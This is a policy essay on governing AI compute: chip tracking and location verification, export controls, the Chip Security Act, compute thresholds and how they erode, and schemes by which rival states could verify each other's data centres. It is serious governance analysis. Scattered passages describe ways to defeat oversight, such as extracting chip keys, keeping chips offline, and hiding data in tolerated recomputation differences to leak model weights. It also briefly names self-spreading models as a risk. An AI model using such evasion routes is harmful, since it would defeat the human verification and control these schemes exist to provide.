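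The US government already uses chip factories as a checkpoint. It presumes that certain advanced processors from designers it has not approved are restricted AI chips, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. A rule issued in November 2026 leaves manufacturers fewer ways to do so, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This makes it harder for a front company to order AI chips under another description. But American officials can't count the output of factories inside China unless China lets them in.

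A registry would track chips after they leave the factory. Each chip would have a unique identity, and its owners would have to report whenever it was sold, moved or destroyed. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy, so some researchers want to identify chips by tiny manufacturing variations that work like a fingerprint, though the security of this method needs more study. The registry itself needs no new science, but someone would have to check that the chips are where their owners say they are.

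Nobody kept such a registry for the chips already in use. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors, data-centre operators and cloud companies, often in several countries, and buyers can resell them. This is why Epoch AI could trace most frontier chips to an owner but few to a building. Officials can search customs data for suspicious trade routes, and satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre. Small sites are harder to detect because they use little power. In Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s, each chip accounts for about 1.25 kilowatts, so 16 chips would need about 20 kilowatts, roughly what three electric cars draw from home chargers.

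Checking the inventory of a known site takes little work. Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips at a data centre and the owner has secretly shipped 100 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen chips from the registry has about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The method works only if the inspector chooses the chips and can insist on seeing them.

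A chip supplier can refuse to sell more chips to a customer that resists inspection, but it cannot force the customer to comply. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, in June 2025 after inspecting its sites. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that Megaspeed seemed not to want the inspectors "to look at some of the boxes". Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and Nvidia is still investigating.

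### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known position can check a chip's location over the internet, without a visit. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends the result back, and the server times the exchange. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance, and the key shows which chip replied.

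Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a signal, the signals have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away, because that round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

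An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel. The fibre figure is not quite a hard limit, because radio signals travel faster through air, at about 300 km per millisecond. A smuggler with a perfect radio link could therefore extend the radius to 1,500 km, which would still not reach China from Singapore.

The method may cause more trouble for honest owners, who may struggle to prove where their chips are, than for cheats. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a chip close to the server might take 30 milliseconds to reply. The server could then confirm only that the chip is within 3,000 km, an area that includes part of southern China. The remedy is to put servers near where chips are supposed to be. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis the feasibility paper cites, think that several dozen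 servers would be enough and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Engineers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

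Nvidia now offers its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and supplies records for government audits. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. This is a real advance, but 100,000 chips are a very small share of the world's stock, and the customers most willing to install the tool are probably not smuggling chips.

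A smuggler could get around a location check by extracting the chip's secret key and having another device reply from a permitted country, or by keeping the chip offline. The rules therefore have to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate. Even an accurate reply shows only where the chip is, so a chip in Malaysia passes whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI company is using it.

### Attestation and usage limits

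The secret key is part of a technique called remote attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report about itself that someone elsewhere can check. Nvidia fuses a key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it accepts only software with a valid signature, and its report can show that nobody has altered that software. Cloud companies use the feature to reassure customers that their data is safe on a shared machine.

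Governments would need much stronger protection than that, because the likely cheater owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting data inside a processor, is a discouraging precedent because researchers repeatedly broke into it, either by exploiting tiny side effects of a calculation or by inducing faults in the processor. Attestation could one day also help inspectors check what chips are computing, but Nvidia's version did not work across many chips at once when the feasibility paper appeared in April 2026.

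Usage limits go further, because they would let an authority control a chip after its sale. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, a chip needs a signed licence that allows a set amount of computing. Thousands of small security circuits count down the allowance, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip cannot work without. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly until it receives a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would need 400 million transistors, only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. A milder scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

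Nobody has built a working prototype. The feasibility paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years for it to spread widely enough. If they started now, the limits would be in general use between about 2032 and 2034. Governments would need another way to control the chips already in data centres.

The paper sorts twenty hardware measures by readiness. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no fundamental research, while "needs research" measures are plausible but have no working prototype.

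| Measure | What it offers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict who may buy chips | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | Confirms which chips are at a known site | Usable now |
| Analysis of trade data | Points to likely smuggling routes | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Records each chip's owner and location | Near-term |
| Location check by software | Places a chip within a region | Near-term |
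| Tamper-resistant location check | Does the same against an owner who attacks the chip | Needs research |
| Attestation a hostile state cannot defeat | Proves a chip's identity and software | Needs research |
| Usage limits and licences in the chip | Stop or slow an unlicensed chip | Needs research |
| Limits on links between chips | Prevent owners from building large clusters | Speculative |

These ratings come from a review of published work, not from new tests, and Nvidia's recent moves suggest that the rating for software location checks is already a little too cautious. The overall pattern is still convincing. Governments could soon have decent tools for locating chips, at least when owners cooperate, but they are years away from being able to control chips held by a hostile owner.

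That delay is risky, because putting new circuits into every AI chip is practical only while a few companies make all the chips. The feasibility paper warns that this period is ending, and that developing and spreading the hardware may take about as long as the period lasts. Governments that wait for a treaty before paying for the research may start too late.

### What export controls have achieved

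Estimates of smuggling are rough. Researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia had earlier said that it had found no evidence of diversion, but at December's hearing Huang told senators he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The government is not well placed to stop it either, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to the very limited resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

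How much a leak of 140,000 chips matters depends on the purpose of the controls. It is tolerable if the aim is to keep China behind. If the chips were all H100s, they would have less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, and they would probably be scattered among many buyers.

Chip smuggling would be very serious under MIRI's draft treaty, which would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Just 1 per cent of the smuggled chips, 1,400 H100s in one building, could complete a run of that size in about three weeks. The building would need less than two megawatts, so it would be much harder to spot than a frontier data centre. A treaty with limits that low would have to begin with a search for chips already smuggled, and some of their owners would have broken the law to get them.

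Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips in other countries, which is easier than smuggling them. At a hearing he chaired, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Controls on shipping did not prevent this because the chips never entered China.

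A US rule has restricted remote access to advanced chips since 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which the US government considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

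The rule closes a large gap, but it could reduce oversight. Rented chips stay in a known building outside China, and the operator can cut off the customer the same day, which nobody outside China can do with a smuggled chip. If the rule pushes Chinese developers from renting to smuggling, or to chips made in China, they will have less computing power, but the United States will know less about what they do with it.

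There are signs that the controls hurt Chinese AI developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. Moonshot's figure is a second-hand forecast for a worst case, and the rule is too new for its effects to be known. Still, the companies' complaints are consistent with the large American lead in compute.

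Kimi K3 came very near the frontier after almost four years of export controls. Chinese developers could rent advanced chips abroad for most of that time, so the model is a poor test of what they could do without them.

Export controls do not make Chinese models safer. A developer that is short of chips has less computing power for both training and safety tests, and it may cut the tests first. American developers gain time, but the controls do not require them to use it for safety work. The record of export controls therefore supports the claim that one country can slow another's AI development, but separate evidence is needed to show that this prevents catastrophes.

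### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require chip tracking. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. As first written, the bill required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them.

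A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliably show whether anyone has diverted a chip, using techniques that are already feasible. The department could choose internet-based location checks or settle for periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Within the same year, it would also have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS of any chip whose location the mechanism failed to confirm and of any sign of tampering.

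Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, makes two criticisms of the bill that seem right. It calls for "periodic" inspections but does not say they must be unannounced, so a smuggler could borrow or move chips before the inspectors arrived. It is also slow. The first requirements were originally due after 180 days, but stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law, because the department would have two years to study them and another two to act, and it could decide not to act at all. Rehman also regrets that the bill permits the department to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, but does not require it to. Such a record would start the registry that a later treaty would need.

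The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him otherwise in private. In an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November, he recalled that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Foster said they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

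Independent experts told Reuters that Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, was right that the technology is readily available. The tests on H100s and Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers also support this. Without that support, his memory of a private conversation would be weak evidence, since he is promoting his own bill. The bill requires only what is practicable, and one permitted method is counting the chips in person. The industry's objection would be reasonable if the bill instead required tracking that no state could defeat.

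Nvidia has also objected to any "kill switch" or "backdoor" in its products. In *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the bill requires neither. Leaving them out makes the bill easier to pass but limits what it can do. The bill would help officials learn that a chip had gone missing, but they would still have to recover it or punish the seller by ordinary means.

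The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks in early December saying that export-control legislation from Cotton and others was "baked into" the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

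Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The system would check the licence before the chip could connect. This would move American policy from tracking chips to controlling them, and it would depend on the hardware that is least ready.

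## Will limits on computing power keep tracking danger?

Knowing where the chips are helps only if dangerous models need a lot of them. Current laws and MIRI's draft treaty both rely on this assumption, because they single out models by how much computing power was used to train them.

### What the legal thresholds measure and trigger

A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins:

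training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the threshold in European law but below the one in California law.

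| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. |
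| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer had to notify the government, describe how it protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. |

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Commission can change the European threshold and can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act counts the compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data as well as on the main run. Regulators mostly have to rely on the totals developers report, because no jurisdiction examined in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had an independent technical way to check them.

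None of these laws bans training a large model, but MIRI's draft treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is a rough measure of danger, and it may be good enough for choosing which models to examine more closely but too rough for deciding which ones to prohibit.

### Hooker's critique and the "first filter" reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Within two years, the best score on a public leaderboard among models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from 39 to 77 per cent. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many weights.

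Thresholds count operations rather than weights, so that comparison is less damaging to them than it looks. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Still, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which is a real problem for anyone who treats compute as a measure of capability.

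Hooker also points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and one model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. Two models with the same training compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one reset each year to cover the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures.

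Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and recommend it only as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer scrutiny. Capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits the first step because developers know it before training, it is easy to calculate, outsiders can check it, and a compute threshold mostly spares small companies. Capability tests measure something closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

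This is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold faces some paperwork and testing, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that duties such as registration have little downside. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about misses, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach the second step. Hooker's moving threshold would not fully solve this either, because it would select a fixed share of models regardless of how many are dangerous.

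*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. By that standard, the European and Californian laws use compute properly, but MIRI's ceiling does not. Heim and Koessler are slightly more permissive because they accept compute-based precautions that regulators can lift if they prove unnecessary. MIRI's ceiling allows some exceptions, but it is meant to stop models before anyone can test them, so it relies much more heavily on compute as a proxy for danger.

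Training compute has already become a less reliable proxy for capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. One counterexample, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. A compute threshold would probably have caught both models anyway, but a regulator who ranked them by compute would have put them in the wrong order.

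A fixed threshold also catches more models every year as developers spend more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Regulators who raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable will miss more of the smaller models, just as those models become more capable.

### Better algorithms and data

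MIRI's treaty paper cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but published estimates go as high as 60 times. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4 times.

The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, its author measured how fast the lowest compute used to reach that level fell. The average, weighted by the author's judgement, was a factor of 60 a year, and the median was 16. The author expects about 20 in the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood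 driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

The estimates vary so much because few developers disclose their training compute and because some train their models to do well on the tests used to compare them. Fitting a trend to a handful of models can produce absurd estimates, in one case 30,000-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is best treated as a high-end estimate, since even its author expects a lower one.

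Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to develop today. If methods become r times as efficient each year, it will take only 10²⁴ FLOP after ln 100 / ln r years. The last column below shows when 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could develop the capability within a year, assuming that they perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in that time.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁴ after | 16 H100s could do it in a year after |
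|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 times | 18 months | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 13 months | 18 months |

These rates may not continue if governments limit compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from switching to the transformer and from better balancing model size with the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady supply of new ones.

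If algorithmic progress depends on compute, a cap on compute would also slow some of the progress that would otherwise weaken the cap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

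The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap would probably slow the erosion, but it would be unwise to count on more than that.

### More computation for each answer

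Developers can also get better results by using more compute to run a finished model, which is called inference. The model can then reason through more steps, or make many attempts and choose the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) offers the rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would therefore gain 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 powers of ten and perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, but the law would still count it as a 10²⁴ FLOP model.

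Extra computation helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Many methods stop improving results beyond a certain amount of computation, though researchers are raising that limit. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that let a model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. It adds that tools and supporting software can also raise a model's capabilities, at little cost and in ways its developer may not foresee.

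Longer reasoning still requires chips, so it weakens limits on training more than it weakens control over compute in general. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, needs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens. An answer that used ten thousand times as many operations would occupy one H100 for almost an hour and a half at 40 per cent of its rated speed. Sixteen H100s could produce about 280 such answers a day. That is far too few to serve the public or replace a research department, but it could be plenty for a small group with a few important questions.

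Regulators have barely begun to deal with this. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the European, American and British threshold schemes attached no duties to inference. Ord explains that rewriting them would be difficult because a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used the model, so the same model could be legal for one customer and restricted for another. One alternative is a lower training threshold for models that have learned to benefit from long reasoning.

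Governments could also put duties on the companies that run the models. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor or restrict inference. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a state running its own models. Goemans and colleagues would keep the existing rules on models and add others for cloud providers, AI agents and the systems that companies build around models.

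### Distillation from stronger models

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model learns from selected, high-quality answers instead of extracting everything from raw text, so it needs far less compute. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer weights and 3 per cent of the training compute.

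At the same ratio, a developer could copy most of what a 10²⁶ FLOP model can do with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold. DistilBERT is a small model from 2019, so the ratio may not hold for modern systems. The European rule on synthetic data partly addresses this problem by counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but that is usually small compared with the compute used to train the teacher.

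Distillation requires somebody to train a stronger model first, so it spreads capabilities from the frontier to other developers but does little to push the frontier forward. A ceiling on the largest training runs would therefore also limit what others could distil, whereas a rule that only requires reports from the leading developers would not. This makes distillation a bigger problem for a country protecting its lead than for a worldwide halt.

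### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several of its data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many participants contribute chips over the internet and nobody has overall control.

Neither training across several big sites nor decentralised training reduces the total compute a model needs, so a threshold in FLOP still means the same thing. But both make it harder for a government to see that someone has crossed it. The problem is modest when a large company uses several big sites, because each site is still visible. Decentralised training is harder to detect and leaves no single operator to hold responsible, but when Kryś and colleagues wrote, it had produced only fairly small models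 that performed worse than others of their size. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because these companies can adopt the same techniques and have far more chips.

If governments responded by requiring smaller clusters to register, a halt would become more intrusive well before it became impossible.

### "The Closing Window"

If compute thresholds are becoming a less reliable guide to danger, governments that might one day want to restrain AI could wait too long. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026 by MIRI's Peter Barnett, examines fifteen ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse. It uses MIRI's draft treaty as its model of restraint.

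| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and spread on its own | | |
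| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

All five nearly irreversible developments concern knowledge or software. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm, for example. The list includes merely developing a catastrophically dangerous model, because the developer could not prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy. Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. By that definition, developers may be close to building such a model.

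The developments also make one another worse. Untracked chips matter more as algorithms improve, because each chip can then do more.

Barnett has five recommendations for governments:

- **Track existing chips**, put location checks into new ones, and steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres.
- **Keep chip production concentrated** by restricting exports of the machines that make chips.
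- **Pay for research on monitoring**, so that inspectors can tell training from inference and ordinary use can continue during a halt.
- **Follow AI capabilities** through mandatory reports, whistleblower protection and perhaps resident inspectors.
- **Start talking to rivals**, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centres.

Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little and wants governments to take them now, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

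### Whether early action follows

The argument is strong on timing, because on-chip usage limits would probably not be in general use before about 2032, even if work started now. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, the low estimate, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10²³ by then. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, the middle estimate, it would take about 3 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 could perform in nine days. Progress may well slow before then, but on the middle estimate the limits could no longer contain anything that developers can build today. They could still contain models well beyond today's frontier. A dangerous capability that first appeared at 10²⁸ FLOP would come within reach of the same hardware two years later than one that takes 10²⁶ today at the middle rate, and about four years later at the low rate.

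The recommendations fit the diagnosis less well. Most of them deal with chips, monitoring and diplomacy, where Barnett rates the damage as reversible or difficult to reverse. None would slow algorithmic progress or stop a company from training a dangerous model, although better reporting might give governments warning. If the irreversible developments are the main worry, the argument supports restricting research or halting much sooner, which would be far more expensive. The recommended measures would preserve the option of a halt, but a government would have to use it before better methods made the chip controls ineffective.

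A government also cannot decide how much precaution is justified from uncertainty about the point of no return alone. That uncertainty would have been just as good a reason to act in 2020, and it will be just as good in 2030 if nothing has gone wrong by then. The government must also estimate how likely it is to want a halt and weigh the downsides of each precaution.

On that basis, reporting rules, a chip registry and research on monitoring are easy to justify. They are cheap, they lose value if delayed, and they would help with export controls or pacing even if no halt ever came. Steering small buyers away from owning chips is harder to defend purely as insurance. It would immediately make universities and small companies depend on a few cloud providers, even if no government ever wanted to stop AI development.

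## Can rival states check each other's data centres?

Research on monitoring deserves early funding because a treaty would require states to prove something that nobody can yet prove. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, each would have to show the other that hundreds of thousands of chips had done only permitted work for years. The simplest proof would be to open the records, but these contain model weights, training methods and customers' messages, and a rival that could read them could copy the model. Each state would therefore need a way to prove that it has kept the rules while revealing almost nothing else.

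Engineers call the party that must show compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Each state in a treaty between rivals has both roles.

### Four tasks and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a declaration. The prover says which large clusters it owns and what it has run on them. The verifier then has four tasks:

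1. Confirm that the declared work is accurate. A prover might record a secret training run as weather forecasting.
2. Confirm that the declared work meets the rules, for example that a model passed a required safety test before wide release.
3. Confirm that the known clusters did no undeclared work as well.
4. Confirm that there are no unknown clusters.

A state that wants to cheat needs only one gap, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as the weakest of the four. If inspection of declared data centres were perfect, such a state would build an undeclared one. It could also combine a little hidden work at declared sites with a small secret cluster, and Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limits for each task low enough to account for this combination.

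They describe six layers of verification. Each is a group of similar methods that could, if fully developed, cover all four tasks by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of what it has run | The verifier has to trust chips that its rival owns and may have made |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
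| Analogue sensors | Power and other readings show whether the chips did more work than the prover declared | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and hackers look for violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

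States could use the three layers that rely on people almost immediately. Large projects have many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But the layers are less independent than they seem, because a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and much human spying at the same time. Baker and colleagues also warned that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs. This is a bigger worry now that AI does so much of the work of building AI.

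The technical layers do not depend on people revealing what they know, but Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around them until there is much more research. Their methods are also designed to detect work that uses thousands of chips for months, so they would not necessarily catch the small clusters that MIRI worries about in its draft treaty.

### One request, from tap to verdict

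Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the most detailed plan for checking known clusters. The plan combines network taps with recomputation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the tap.

Suppose a customer's question to a chatbot reaches a monitored data centre through an optical fibre. A tap on the line copies the passing data and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The same data always give the same hash, and any change gives a different one, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. The tap treats the question, the answer and everything else on the line as a single stream, and it sends the verifier only the hashes.

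The prover keeps the original data and a list of what each stretch of traffic was. It can't later pass off altered data as the original, because the altered data wouldn't match the hashes the verifier already holds.

Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the one that covers this customer's question. The prover must send the original data to computers in a sealed room inside its own data centre, which hash it again. If the hash matches, they run the declared model on the same question and check whether it produces the same answer. Software then checks whether the model was approved and the use was permitted. If every check passes, only a confirmation leaves the room, and the verifier never reads the question.

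A prover that cannot produce matching data fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, either the prover's records are false or there was a technical fault, and the two sides investigate.

The rerun has to match the original exactly, because if the verifier tolerated small differences, the prover could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a little over two days. An exact match is hard to achieve because chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and eventually a word in the answer. The prover therefore has to log details such as the chip type, the software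 version and how many requests the chips processed together.

Storing the evidence is comparatively easy. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of the prover's records for 100,000 chips processing customer requests at full speed would need about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. They deliberately chose wasteful assumptions, so the real figure should be lower.

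### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

A chip that both countries trusted would make these checks much simpler, but it may be impossible to build one. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in the silicon, without adding or moving any components. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

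The design avoids the problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. The prover might fear that the verifier's tap sends out secrets along with the hashes, so a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The splitter is made by fusing two glass fibres so that the light divides between them. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own data and checks them against the copy.

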